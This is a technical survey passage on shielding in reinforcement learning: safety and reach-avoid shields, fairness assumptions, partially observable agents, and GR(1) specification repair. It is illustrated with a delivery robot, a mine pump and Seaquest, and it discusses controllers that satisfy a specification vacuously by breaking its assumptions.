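Safety alone is sometimes almost enough for an agent to complete its task. Alshiekh and colleagues trained an agent on a small maze modelled on Pac-Man, with a reward for visiting every field and a penalty for meeting a ghost. The shielded agent cleared the maze from the first episode, before it could have learned much. Presumably the maze has no traps, so an agent that keeps moving and never gets caught eventually covers all of it.

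Könighofer and colleagues warn that shields can also slow learning, since visiting unsafe states may help an agent understand its task, and a restrictive shield may keep it from exploring enough to find the best policy. However, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* reports that agents trained with a more permissive filter on Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, committed no violations during training and matched or exceeded the final performance of unfiltered agents.

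### Turning "eventually" into a number

A designer could try to write the liveness property directly into the reward instead of tuning rewards and penalties. For the delivery robot, the obvious choice is a reward of 1 on delivery and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. A policy's return is then exactly its probability of delivering, and waiting forever returns 0.

This reward does not penalize delay. Going to the door and trying until it opens is worth 1, and so is waiting once before doing the same. After perfect training, *wait* and *go* therefore have equal values at Depot. A robot that picks any action with the highest value may pick *wait* at every step, and each choice is consistent with an optimal policy even though the whole sequence earns nothing. The same difficulty rules out a maximally permissive shield for the goal. A policy that keeps trying every permitted action would not get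 stuck on the tie, though it might hide instead.

Discounting breaks the tie. With γ = 0.9, going at once is worth γ/(2 − γ), or about 0.82, and waiting one step first is worth about 0.74. But discounting can also make a faster, less reliable route optimal. Suppose the robot can throw the parcel from Depot, which delivers it at once with probability 0.85 and otherwise leaves the robot in Nook without it. The throw is safe, so the shield permits it. Throwing is worth 0.85, more than the door route's 0.82, so the optimal robot throws, and 15 percent of its parcels never arrive. For γ above about 0.92, it would use the door and deliver them all. If the throw worked 99 times in 100, γ would have to exceed 0.995. Any discount factor below 1 is too low for some model, and the designer needs the probabilities to know which values are high enough.

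Goals that recur or must be met in a certain order need a more complex reward. Krasowski and colleagues describe two common ways to turn a temporal-logic formula into a reward. The first scores how strongly a run satisfies the formula, and the second translates the formula into an automaton that reads the run and generates the reward. Hahn and colleagues (2019) developed an influential version of the second in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. For the goal "deliver again and again, for ever", their automaton marks each delivery, and a run satisfies the formula if it contains infinitely many marks.

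Hahn and colleagues end the run with probability 1 − ζ at each mark, where ζ is slightly below 1, and give a reward of 1 when that happens. Rewarding every mark would reintroduce the trade-offs of discounting. A run with infinitely many marks earns the reward with probability 1, while a run with only k marks earns it with probability 1 − ζᵏ. A robot that delivers five parcels and then hides has an expected reward of 0.41 if ζ is 0.9, but only 0.05 if ζ is 0.99.

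They prove that every finite model has a threshold below 1 such that, for any ζ above it, the policy most likely to earn the payment is also the most likely to satisfy the formula. The threshold depends on the model's transition probabilities, which a learning agent typically does not know. A larger ζ is more likely to exceed the threshold, but it makes the payment rarer and learning slower.

Yang, Littman and Carbin proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) that this difficulty is not specific to one method. They considered algorithms that must, with high probability, produce a nearly optimal policy after a number of steps that depends only on the problem size and the required accuracy and confidence. Such an algorithm exists for a temporal-logic formula if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula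 holds. One therefore exists for "arrive within ten steps" but not for "eventually arrive".

A variant of the delivery task shows why. Two one-way corridors lie behind Depot, each with a door at the end. One door opens with a small probability p at each try, and the other never opens. The robot has to find out during training which door works. Suppose N training steps were always enough to find out. N does not depend on p, so let p be 1/(100N). With a probability of about 99 percent, neither door opens during training, and the robot's experience is the same whichever door works. Any policy it then settles on picks the working corridor at most half the time in one of the two cases, although the best policy in that case arrives with probability 1.

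With a ten-step deadline, the same ignorance does little harm. Even the right corridor leads to a delivery in time with probability at most 10p, so choosing the wrong one loses almost nothing. Discounting has the same effect. With γ = 0.9, a prize of 1 behind that door is worth at most 10p. Both the deadline and discounting make the problem learnable by giving little or no weight to very late deliveries, which still count under "eventually".

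"Never collide" also fails the test of Yang and colleagues, because no fixed number of steps is enough to decide whether it holds. Shields avoid this problem by computing safety from a model instead of learning it from samples, and similar knowledge helps with the goal. If the designer knows that a working door opens at least once in 100 tries on average, 459 failed tries in a row are enough to identify a broken door with 99 percent confidence. If the model already shows which door can open, the robot doesn't need to test them.

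## Shields that keep the goal reachable

A safety shield lets the delivery robot into Nook because nothing bad happens there. To keep the robot out, a designer can instead compute the reach-avoid region, the set of states from which some policy avoids the bad states and reaches the goal with probability 1. A reach-avoid shield permits an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in this region.

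### Computing the region

The computation starts with every state except the bad ones and removes states in rounds. Let R₀ be that starting set, and treat the task as over once the robot reaches Goal, so that Goal always stays in the set. Round n + 1 has three steps:

1. In each state s of Rₙ, keep only the actions a for which all of T(s, a) lies inside Rₙ.
2. Search backwards from Goal along the kept actions. The search reaches a state if at least one outcome of one of its kept actions is Goal or a state that the search has already reached.
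3. Let Rₙ₊₁ be Goal and the states that the search reached. If Rₙ₊₁ equals Rₙ, stop.

Every round except the last removes at least one state, so the procedure ends. For the delivery robot it takes two rounds.

| Round | Kept actions | States that the search reaches | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *wait*, *go* and *hide* at Depot; *try* and *back* at Door; *wait* at Nook | Door, Depot | Nook |
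| 2 | *wait* and *go* at Depot; *try* and *back* at Door | Door, Depot | None |

The region is Depot, Door and Goal. The shield still blocks *force* and now also blocks *hide*, which always leads outside the region.

A single search for traps would have given the same answer here, but not in general. Suppose Depot has an exit to a state called Yard, where the only action is to throw the parcel over a wall. The throw delivers the parcel with probability 0.85 and otherwise leaves the robot in Nook. Yard is not a trap, since the goal is reachable from it, and the first round keeps it. But that round removes Nook, so the throw can now lead outside the set. The second round discards the throw and removes Yard, and the third discards the exit to Yard.

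The final set contains exactly the states from which some policy reaches Goal with probability 1. From each state in the set, a path of kept actions leads to Goal, and a robot that always takes the next action on a shortest such path has at least some fixed positive chance of arriving within a fixed number of steps. If it fails, it is still in the set and has at least that chance again, so it arrives with probability 1. Conversely, the procedure never removes a state from which some policy succeeds with probability 1. Such a policy visits only states with this property, so its actions stay inside the set in every round, and one of its runs gives the search a path to Goal.

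*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) distinguishes two conditions on a set of states. The set is deadlock-free if every state in it has an action whose outcomes all stay in the set. It is productive if a path of such actions leads from every state in it to the goal. The set containing only Nook is deadlock-free but not productive. A safety shield needs only a deadlock-free set, while a reach-avoid shield needs a productive one. A reach-avoid shield can use a smaller productive set, but it then blocks more actions. For instance, a shield built on the set of Door and Goal, which is productive, would block *back*, and a robot starting at Depot would already be outside the set.

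The computation uses the probabilities only to determine which outcomes are possible, so the shield would be the same if the door opened once in a million tries. A run in which the door never opens is possible, but it has probability 0. In the adversarial version of the example, the environment can choose that run, so the region shrinks to Goal alone unless the designer makes assumptions about the environment.

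### What the shield still permits

The reach-avoid shield removes one obstacle to learning by eliminating traps. A robot learning in a real building can no longer get stuck in Nook by hiding once, so it can keep returning to Depot and Door and trying every permitted action. The shield also blocks a throw from Depot that succeeds 85 percent of the time, no matter how attractive discounting makes it.

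A shield that keeps the goal reachable doesn't eliminate stalls or loops. Waiting at Depot keeps the robot in the region, so the shield permits it at every step. The robot may also go to Door and back forever, because *go* and *back* are both permitted. So if a trained policy picks *force* at Door and a post-shield replaces it with *back*, the loop described earlier remains.

The shield for recurring goals in *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* has the same limitation. According to the paper, the goals remain achievable from every state the agent visits, but the shield does not enforce them. Whether the agent reaches them still depends on its policy, so guaranteeing that it does requires an assumption about that policy.

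### The fairness theorem

Carr and colleagues assume that the policy is fair, meaning that in any state it visits infinitely often, it takes every permitted action infinitely often. They prove that under a reach-avoid shield, every fair, admissible policy avoids the bad states and reaches the goal with probability 1.

The policy need not be good at the task. It may have learned nothing, or favor waiting over going, as long as it never entirely stops choosing any permitted action. Könighofer and colleagues mention occasional random actions as a sufficient assumption, and these are one way to meet this fairness condition.

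To see why the theorem holds, suppose a fair, admissible policy had a positive probability of never reaching Goal.

1. The region is finite, so a run that never ends must visit some state s in it infinitely often.
2. Since s is in the region, a path of permitted actions leads from s to Goal. By fairness, the policy takes the first action on this path from s infinitely often.
3. Each time, the next state on the path follows with the same positive probability. With probability 1 it therefore follows infinitely often.
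4. The run thus visits that next state infinitely often too, and the argument applies again. After finitely many repetitions it arrives at Goal, which contradicts the assumption that the run never gets there.

If the delivery robot keeps returning to Depot, it takes *go* infinitely often. It therefore visits Door and takes *try* infinitely often, and eventually finds the door open. Junges and colleagues sketch a version of the proof based on the groups of states a run can never leave once it enters them. Every such group inside the region must contain the goal.

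The second step needs the shield to permit the actions on the path, but the definition in both papers requires only that every permitted action keep the agent in the region. A shield that permits only *wait* at Depot meets this requirement. Under that shield, a robot that waits forever takes every permitted action infinitely often, so it is fair and admissible, but it never reaches the goal. The theorem holds if the shield permits every action that cannot lead out of the region, as the shield computed above does.

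### How long arrival can take

Carr and colleagues point out that the theorem sets no limit on the number of steps. In the example, the best policy goes straight to Door and keeps trying, which takes 3 steps on average.

Now let the robot choose uniformly among its permitted actions. Let x be the expected number of steps to Goal from Depot, and y the number from Door. At Depot, the robot waits or goes with probability 1/2 each, so

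x = 1 + x/2 + y/2, which gives x = 2 + y.

At Door, each step reaches Goal with probability 1/4, stays at Door with probability 1/4 and returns to Depot with probability 1/2, so

y = 1 + y/4 + x/2, which gives y = 4/3 + 2x/3.

Together these give x = 10 and y = 8. Under the safety shield, the same random robot ends in Nook three times out of four. Under the reach-avoid shield it always delivers, but it takes more than three times as long as necessary.

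The gap can be far larger. Suppose the door is replaced by a corridor of n cells, and at each step the robot either moves forward or goes back to the start, with equal probability. To arrive, it must move forward n times in a row, which takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 steps on average. With 10 cells that is 2,046 steps, and with 20 it is over two million, although the best policy needs only 20. Even with a single choice, no bound on the average wait covers all fair policies. A robot that picks *go* with probability 1/1,000 at each step waits about 1,000 steps on average, and a designer who knows only that the policy is fair can't rule out a probability of one in a billion.

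Carr and colleagues mention that designers can also compute shields for reaching the goal within a fixed number of steps or a fixed budget. Such a shield comes with a bound, but it brings back the difficulties of deadlines.

### When exploration stops

Carr and colleagues' example of a fair policy is one that takes every allowed action with positive probability. Such a policy is fair if its probabilities depend only on the current state, because they then have a smallest value. But the probabilities usually change during training, and many training schedules reduce exploration over time.

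Suppose the robot has come to prefer waiting, and at its t-th step at Depot it picks *go* with probability 1/(t + 1)². The chance is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second and 1/16 at the third, so it is always positive. Yet the probability that the robot never picks *go* is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16) … = 1/2.

Half of such robots stall forever. If the probability is 1/(t + 1) instead, the robot's chance of still being at Depot after t steps is also 1/(t + 1). This chance tends to zero, so the robot leaves with probability 1. But the sum of these chances over all t is infinite, so the expected wait is infinite.

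After training, designers often deploy a deterministic policy that takes the action with the highest estimated value in each state. This policy is unfair if it keeps returning to a state with more than one permitted action. The robot may still deliver, as it does under the best policy, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. If waiting has the highest estimate at Depot, because the reward is too low or training ended too early, the deployed robot waits forever, even though the same shield was enough during training.

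One remedy is to keep some randomness after training. For example, the robot could pick uniformly at random among its permitted actions on one step in ten and otherwise follow its learned preferences.

| Preference at Depot | Expected steps without randomness | Expected steps with randomness |
|---|---|---|
| *go* | 3 | 3.3 |
| *wait* | Never arrives | 24.2 |

Both robots prefer *try* at Door. The randomness slows the competent robot by about 9 percent and gets the stalled one to the goal. It is also safe, since the shield limits random actions like any others. But in the long corridor, a robot with the wrong preference in every cell would need 20 lucky choices in a row, so a little randomness would be useless in practice. Forcing the agent to move requires a different kind of shield.

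### Transitions that exist only in the model

The theorem also requires the model to have exactly the transitions that are possible in reality, whereas a shield that only avoids bad states still works if the model has extra ones.

The reason is that the procedure's two tests respond differently to extra outcomes. The first step requires all outcomes of an action to stay in the set, so an extra outcome can only make the test harder to pass and the shield more cautious. Safety shields use only this kind of test. The backward search requires only some outcome to lead towards Goal, so an extra outcome can make the test easier to pass.

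Suppose the model includes a caretaker who sometimes lets the robot out of Nook, so that *wait* at Nook can lead to Depot, but the real building has no caretaker. The search now reaches Nook through Depot, so the region includes Nook and the shield permits *hide*. A fair robot may then hide before it delivers, and in the real building it never gets out. A robot that chooses uniformly ends up in Nook three times out of four, as it did under the safety shield. It never crashes, so the safety half of the guarantee holds, but the other half fails because the model contains one wrong transition.

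Missing transitions are also harmful. If the real robot can slip from Door into Nook but the model omits this transition, the shield permits a step that may trap the robot.

The designer has to know which probabilities are zero, but the others do not have to be accurate. No amount of data can directly show that a probability is zero, because an event that never occurred in a thousand trials may just be rare. If the designer models a door that has been welded shut as one that rarely opens, the shield will let the agent keep trying to open it forever.

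*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a model estimated from data, with a range for each transition probability. It requires the best policy to have at least probability θ, rather than probability 1, of reaching the target before any unsafe state, even under the worst probabilities in those ranges. To keep the problem tractable, it ignores past risk and considers only whether the agent can still meet this requirement from now on.

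The fairness theorem fails for thresholds of this type. Suppose θ is 0.8 and Depot has an extra action, *shortcut*, that leads to Nook with probability 0.1 and otherwise back to Depot. After one shortcut, the robot can still deliver with probability 0.9, so a shield that compares this number with θ permits the action every time. A robot that chooses uniformly between *wait*, *go* and *shortcut* at Depot is fair and admissible, but it delivers with probability only 10/13 (about 77 percent). A robot that always takes the shortcut ends up in Nook with probability 1.

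### Agents that cannot see their state

Carr and colleagues developed the shield for agents that receive only partial information, such as a rover with a noisy position sensor. The shield tracks the belief support, which is the set of states the agent might be in, and updates it after each action and observation based only on which transitions are possible. A belief support is bad if it contains any bad state, and it counts as a goal only if all its states are goal states. The procedure for the delivery robot then applies to belief supports, and the shield permits an action only if every belief support it can lead to is in the region.

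The number of belief supports can grow exponentially with the number of states, which makes the region hard to compute. One of the test models used by Junges and colleagues has 816 states and about 8 × 10²⁵ belief supports. They therefore start with a small region and expand it. A solver for logical constraints looks for a simple policy that succeeds from some belief supports. The algorithm adds these to the region, treats them as new goals, and searches again. The region is productive after every step, so the designer can stop early and still have a correct shield, though a stricter one than necessary.

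This method finished within 15 minutes on all 12 test models, while a standard model checker applied to the belief supports finished on only three. It may not find the largest region, but Junges and colleagues report that it found the same regions as the exact computation on their benchmarks. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) applies such regions to agents that plan by simulating ahead, and splits the regions into factors for large models.

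Another way to scale up is to divide the environment. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, compute a shield for each part and permit only the actions that every shield allows. If a part doesn't contain the goal, they substitute an exit towards a part from which the goal is reachable. Dividing the environment cut the computation time for a 10 × 10 maze from 598 seconds to 55. For a 20 × 20 maze, it took about 27 minutes, while computing a single shield exceeded the time limit. Their proof for the combined shield covers avoiding bad states.

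### Experiments on six tasks

Carr and colleagues tested reach-avoid shields on six grid worlds.

| Task | What the agent must do | Rewards | States | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks | Collect a valuable rock and take it to a drop-off zone | 10 for each of these, −10 for a dangerous rock | 331 | 19 s |
| Refuel | Cross the grid past an obstacle without running out of energy | 10 on arrival | 270 | 6 s |
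| Evade | Reach a door before a faster robot catches it | 10 on arrival | 4,232 | 142 s |
| Avoid | Reach the opposite corner past patrolling robots | 1,000 on arrival, −1,000 if caught, −1 per step | 5,976 | 167 s |
| Intercept | Meet a robot before it leaves by one of two exits | 1,000 or −1,000, −1 per move | 4,705 | 116 s |
| Obstacle | Find the exit of a maze with traps, from an uncertain start | 1,000 at the exit, −1,000 in a trap, −1 per move | 37 | 2 s |

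They trained agents with and without the shield, and with either the raw observations or the belief support as input. Their main results are for REINFORCE, which updates its policy after complete episodes. They ran it for 5,000 episodes and also tested four other learning algorithms.

Averaged over the six tasks, the unshielded agents violated the safety specification 3,153 times in training. An episode can contain at most one violation, so this happened in well over half of the episodes. The shielded agents never violated the specification, and they generally learned faster because their episodes did not end in a crash before they had found any reward. In Obstacle, a robot moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average without a shield, but reached the exit after about 47 with one.

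The belief support also helped, but less. In Obstacle, shielded agents without it needed roughly 2,000 episodes to learn how observations relate to rewards, while those with it learned this quickly. In one test, Carr and colleagues gave an unshielded agent the observation, the belief support and the list of actions the shield would permit, and it still did much worse than a shielded agent with only the observation.

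The results for Evade show that a guarantee without a time limit can mean little in practice. An agent that moved at random reached the door about 1 percent of the time without a shield and 8 percent with one. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because although a random policy is fair, the episodes ended after 350 steps. The shield also barely improved the trained agent. It often blocked nothing, and the actions it did block would rarely have led to a collision.

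In Avoid, an agent without the extra knowledge learned to stay in a corner that the patrolling robots could not reach. It earned −100, the step penalty for a 100-step episode, while the best policy earned 991. A reach-avoid shield would presumably also let the agent stay there, as long as the goal remained reachable from the corner. Carr and colleagues also tried rewarding agents for getting closer to the target, which sped up early learning but could lower the final performance and seemed to encourage unshielded agents to take risks.

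In Refuel, the shield could even make the rover reach the goal less often. Whenever the rover was about to stray too far from a charging station, the shield made it turn back and recharge, so it sometimes needed several attempts to get across. In very short episodes, the shielded rover never reached the goal, while an unshielded one often got there in under 13 steps by risking an empty battery. The difference disappeared as episodes got longer.

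Carr and colleagues switched the shield off after 1,000 episodes, either all at once or by applying it with a probability that gradually fell to zero.

| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out | 27 | 5 |

An agent that has always trained behind a shield has no experience of the blocked actions, so if the shield is suddenly switched off, the agent has to learn their consequences by making mistakes. Phasing the shield out lets the agent make a few of these mistakes while the shield still prevents most of them. Agents whose shield was phased out earned about as much reward as those that kept it. They had learned to follow most of its restrictions, but they still committed some violations, which shows that the safety guarantee ended when the shield was removed.

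## Environment assumptions and their repair

The reach-avoid shield for the delivery robot relies on a door that opens with probability 1/2 at each step. If an adversary may instead keep the door shut forever, no shield can guarantee a delivery. The designer then has to assume something about the environment, for example that the door opens again and again, and the specification requires the robot to deliver only if that assumption holds.

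### GR(1) specifications

Designers often write such conditions in GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1. It is a fragment of linear temporal logic, which describes infinite runs. In this logic, G p means that p holds at every step from now on, F p that it holds at some step from now on, and X p that it holds at the next step. GF p therefore means that p holds infinitely often. A GR(1) specification has the form

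(θᵉ ∧ G ρᵉ ∧ GF J₁ᵉ ∧ … ∧ GF Jₘᵉ) → (θˢ ∧ G ρˢ ∧ GF J₁ˢ ∧ … ∧ GF Jₙˢ).

The left side contains the assumptions about the environment (e), and the right side contains the guarantees of the system (s), here the robot. θ is a condition on the start of the run, ρ is a rule linking each step to the next, and each J is a condition that must hold infinitely often. The θ and ρ parts are safety properties, and the GF parts are liveness properties.

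| Part | Assumption about the environment | Guarantee of the robot |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The robot starts at Depot | None |
| ρ | Each action has the outcome listed in the robot's table, and a *try* succeeds exactly when the door is open | The robot never plays *force* at Door |
| J | The door is open | The robot is at Goal |

In the last row, if the door is open infinitely often, the robot delivers infinitely often, returning to Depot for a new parcel each time. A designer who wants only one delivery can let the robot stay at Goal once it arrives.

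In GR(1) synthesis, the implication from assumptions to guarantees is stricter than in ordinary logic, as Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) explain in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*. Under an ordinary implication, a system would be allowed to break a safety guarantee now if it could force the environment to break an assumption later. Under the strict reading, the system must keep its safety guarantees at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions.

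Computing a controller from an arbitrary temporal-logic formula can take time doubly exponential in the formula's length. GR(1) synthesis takes time polynomial in the number of states, although that number doubles with each yes-or-no variable in the model. In *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues choose GR(1) because its division into assumptions and guarantees is easy to interpret. They add that polynomial-time synthesis lets them recompute the shield while the agent is running.

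### Winning and staying where one can win

A winning strategy for the robot is to go to Door, try until the door opens, return to Depot and start again. If the door is open infinitely often, it is open at some step after the robot reaches Door. The robot is trying at that step, so it delivers, and the same argument applies to the next parcel. If the door is open only finitely often, the assumption is false and the specification holds without any delivery.

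The strategy wins from Depot, Door and Goal. The robot can never reach Goal from Nook or Crash, even if the door opens infinitely often, so both states are losing. The winning region is therefore the one that the reach-avoid shield protects in the probabilistic version. A shield that keeps the robot in this region blocks *force* and *hide* and permits every other action, including *back*.

Suppose the environment opens the door on every step that the robot starts at Depot and shuts it on all others, and the robot chooses uniformly at random among its permitted actions. With probability 1, the robot returns to Depot infinitely often, so the door is open infinitely often and the environment assumption holds. But every *try* fails, so the robot never delivers a parcel, even though it never leaves the winning region.

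This robot's policy is fair, but the fairness theorem for reach-avoid shields does not guarantee that it reaches its goal. The theorem's proof requires each *try* to succeed with the same positive probability, and the assumption "the door is open infinitely often" does not specify when the door is open. The winning strategy succeeds because, unlike the shield, it requires the robot to stay at Door, so the environment must either open the door or violate the assumption.

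This can happen even when the environment isn't hostile. Suppose the door opens on every third step, and the robot repeats the cycle *go*, *try*, *back*. If the door opens whenever the robot sets out from Depot, it will be closed every time the robot tries it.

A stronger assumption would make a fair policy sufficient. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) start from a specification that no system can fulfil and compute an assumption under which one can. They first remove as few of the environment's moves as possible. Then they make some of the remaining moves fair, meaning that if the environment can make such a move infinitely often, it must do so infinitely often.

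For the delivery robot, the designer marks the move from Door to Goal after a *try* as fair. A fair robot that keeps coming back to Door tries infinitely often, so the environment must let it through infinitely often. This assumption is stronger than "open infinitely often" because it concerns the door at the moments when the robot tries it, so the designer has more to check against the real door. It also does not fit the GR(1) format directly, since GR(1) requires each J to hold infinitely often without conditions.

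Choosing an assumption is partly a matter of judgement. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a hardware specification in which every request must eventually be granted, but a cancel signal forbids a grant at the next step. An environment that always sends "cancel" makes this impossible. Assuming that it never sends "cancel" solves the problem, but the resulting system may ignore the signal. Infinitely many weaker assumptions also work, and in some cases no weakest one exists. Finding the smallest set of environment moves to assume fair is NP-hard, so their method finds a set from which no single move can be dropped.

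### When an assumption turns out to be false

*Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) describes a forklift whose specification assumed that its distance sensor would read "clear" after a turn. The developers inspected the synthesized controller and found no fault. In a real room, the forklift made a 90-degree turn in a corner, ended up facing another wall, and stopped.

A conditional specification requires very little once its condition has failed. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system that must work correctly as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 101 arrive, the system may serve none of them and still satisfy its specification.

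Georgescu and colleagues respond by repairing the specification during operation. Their shield permits the actions that keep the agent in the GR(1) winning region. They prove that as long as the environment assumptions hold, the shield always permits at least one action, so the agent never deadlocks. The recurring goals also stay achievable, but liveness is "strictly not enforced", so the agent may still fail to reach them, like the robot that keeps choosing *back* at the wrong moments.

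A monitor compares every observed step with the assumptions. When a step breaks one, normal operation pauses and the repair begins:

1. A learning program, which infers logical rules from examples, weakens the assumptions until the observed run satisfies them.
2. A synthesis tool checks whether the system can still fulfil its guarantees under the weaker assumptions.
3. If it can't, the tool produces a counter-strategy, which is a way for the environment to force a violation. The learning program weakens the guarantees so that this no longer counts as a violation, and repeats this with new counter-strategies until the specification is realizable.
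4. The tool computes a new winning region, and with it a new shield.

The repaired specification allows every run that the old assumptions or the old guarantees allowed. The state where the violation occurred is in the new winning region, so the agent can continue from there without a deadlock.

The repair can drop some of the agent's goals so that the agent can still reach the rest. Suppose the delivery robot's designer had assumed that the door opens at least once in every ten steps. This is a safety property, so the monitor detects a violation after ten steps with the door shut. If the learning program deletes the assumption, delivery can no longer be guaranteed, so the program must also weaken or delete the delivery goal. Without that goal, the winning region is the safe region again, and the new shield permits *hide*. The program could instead replace ten steps with twenty and keep the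 goal. Georgescu and colleagues' procedure tries small departures from the original specification first and resorts to trivial guarantees only if everything less drastic fails.

If the assumption is "the door is open infinitely often", the repair never starts, even if the door has been welded shut, because no finite run can violate the assumption. Georgescu and colleagues suggest that the monitor should warn the engineers when an expected event has not happened for a long time, but should not repair anything on that evidence alone.

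### The mine pump

Their first experiment uses the mine pump. The pump must run one step after high water and be off one step after methane. The original specification makes the usual assumption that high water and methane never occur together, which is true during training but not in deployment. The repair deletes this assumption and limits the pumping rule to steps without methane.

Georgescu and colleagues trained agents for 200,000 steps with DQN, an algorithm that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action. The agents lost reward for high water, for switching the pump and for using electricity, whose price varied by a factor of four. Success is the fraction of episodes that satisfy both repaired rules throughout. The results are averages over ten training runs.

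| Controller | Training success | Deployment reward | Deployment success | Steps overridden in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no shield | 0 | −672 | 0 | None |
| DQN, fixed shield with both original rules | 1 | −747 | 0 | 40% |
| DQN, adaptive shield | 1 | −765 | 1 | 19% |
| Fixed controller computed from the repaired rules | 1 | −1,018 | 1 | Not applicable |

Two other fixed shields, each of which enforced only one of the rules, had no successful episodes in either setting.

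The adaptive shield's reward was only 18 points below that of the fixed shield with both rules, with standard errors of about 7 and 10, so repair made little difference to reward. The adaptive shield also did much better than the fixed controller, which satisfied the same rules but did not let the agent choose when to pump.

The fixed shield's score of 0 makes it look worse than it was. The shielded system spent about 99 percent of its time in deployment inside the winning region. When water and methane rose together, no action satisfied both rules, so the shield let the agent choose. The agent pumped, and the system kept the water rule in every episode but broke the methane rule at least once in each. A fixed shield that switched the pump off in those states would presumably have satisfied the repaired rules as well, so the comparison partly reflects how each shield handles states where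 no action is permitted.

Both rules are safety properties, so success in this experiment does not measure liveness. Georgescu and colleagues also describe an extended specification that requires high water always to recede eventually. An environment that keeps methane present forever could prevent this, so they assume that two methane-free steps in a row occur infinitely often. Two steps are enough because methane at one step forbids pumping only at the next, and in their model the water is no longer high after the pump has run for two steps in a row.

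In this case the shield does force progress. When the water is high and there is no methane, the repaired pumping rule requires the pump to run at the next step, so two methane-free steps bring the water down whatever the agent prefers. The delivery robot's specification sets no such deadline, so whether the robot reaches its goal depends on the policy.

### Seaquest

The second experiment uses the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine shoots enemies, rescues divers and must surface for air. Georgescu and colleagues changed the game so that the submarine loses one of its 64 units of oxygen per step, eight times the original rate. Moving up or down changes its depth by 4, and divers appear at depths 24, 44, 68 and 92. The specification requires the submarine never to run out of oxygen and, as recurring goals, to rescue divers at all four depths. In deployment, the submarine starts losing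 two units per step once its oxygen falls to 48.

In the paper's repair, the learning program deleted the assumption that the rate would not rise at that level. This made the specification unrealizable, so the program removed the goals of rescuing divers at the two greatest depths, 68 and 92. At two units per step, a full supply lasts 32 steps, but diving to those depths and back takes 34 and 46 steps. The two shallower dives take 12 and 22 steps, and the repaired shield keeps those goals achievable.

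The agents learned from the screen image with PPO, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly in small updates. They trained for up to 10 million steps in the constant-rate version. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Shield | Training reward | Training success | Deployment reward | Deployment success | Steps overridden in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 142 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | None |
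| Fixed, considers oxygen only | 377 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 18% |
| Fixed, considers oxygen and depth | 224 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| Repaired before training | 262 | 1 | 76 | 1 | 5% |
| Adaptive | 225 | 1 | 59 | 1 | 6% |

The fixed shields failed in deployment because they let the submarine stay down too long for the new rate of oxygen loss. The adaptive shield did about as well as the one that had the right rate from the start, since the 17-point difference in reward is smaller than the adaptive shield's standard error of 20. Both lost most of their training reward. Georgescu and colleagues suggest that this is because faster oxygen loss leaves less opportunity to collect reward, and because the agents may have memorised a good route through a game that always plays out the same way.

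Success here means only that the submarine never ran out of oxygen, so a submarine that stayed near the surface and ignored every diver could score 1. The reward reflects rescues only in part, because the agent also earns it by shooting enemies. The recurring goals determine which actions the shield permits in this experiment, but neither measure shows whether the agents achieved them.

### Meeting a specification by breaking its assumption

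An environment may also break an assumption because the system forces it to. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning or by injuring a player. Injuring a player is vacuous success, in which the system satisfies its specification only because it has made the assumption false.

In one example, the environment must send infinitely many requests but may not repeat a request before it receives a grant, and the system must eventually grant every request. A system that never grants anything prevents the environment from sending a second request, so the assumption of infinitely many requests is false and the system meets its specification. If each grant were due at the next step, the strict reading of GR(1) would rule this out, because the missing grant would break a safety guarantee first. Since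 grants are only due eventually, there is no step at which the system breaks its guarantee.

Vacuous success can undo the benefit of including the goal in a shield's specification. Suppose Nook lies in front of the sensor that opens the delivery robot's door, so the door stays shut while the robot hides. Hiding there violates the assumption that the door is open infinitely often, which satisfies the specification without a delivery. This puts Nook in the winning region, so a shield that protects this region permits *hide*, and the robot can again get trapped. The proof that the goal stays achievable assumes that the environment satisfies its assumptions, which it cannot do once the robot is in Nook. The mine pump does not have this problem because the pump does not affect the methane.

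Synthesis tools do produce such controllers. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a maze of two rows and three columns, where the rows connect only through the middle column. A robot has to visit the upper left and lower right cells infinitely often. The specification assumes that a moving obstacle in the same maze visits the lower left and upper right cells infinitely often. Since the obstacle has to keep crossing between rows, the robot can wait for it to clear the passage.

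A standard tool found a different solution, in which the robot waits until the obstacle has moved to the upper row, then enters the lower left cell and stays there forever. The obstacle can never visit that cell again, which makes the assumption false, so the robot no longer has to visit its own cells.

Majumdar and colleagues therefore require strategies to be non-conflicting. After every finite run that the strategy allows, the environment must still be able to continue in a way that satisfies its liveness assumptions. Parking in the lower left cell and hiding in front of the door sensor both fail this test. The algorithm has to enforce this requirement. The designer can't add it to the specification as another formula, because a formula is true or false of a single run, and the requirement concerns the whole set of runs that a strategy allows.

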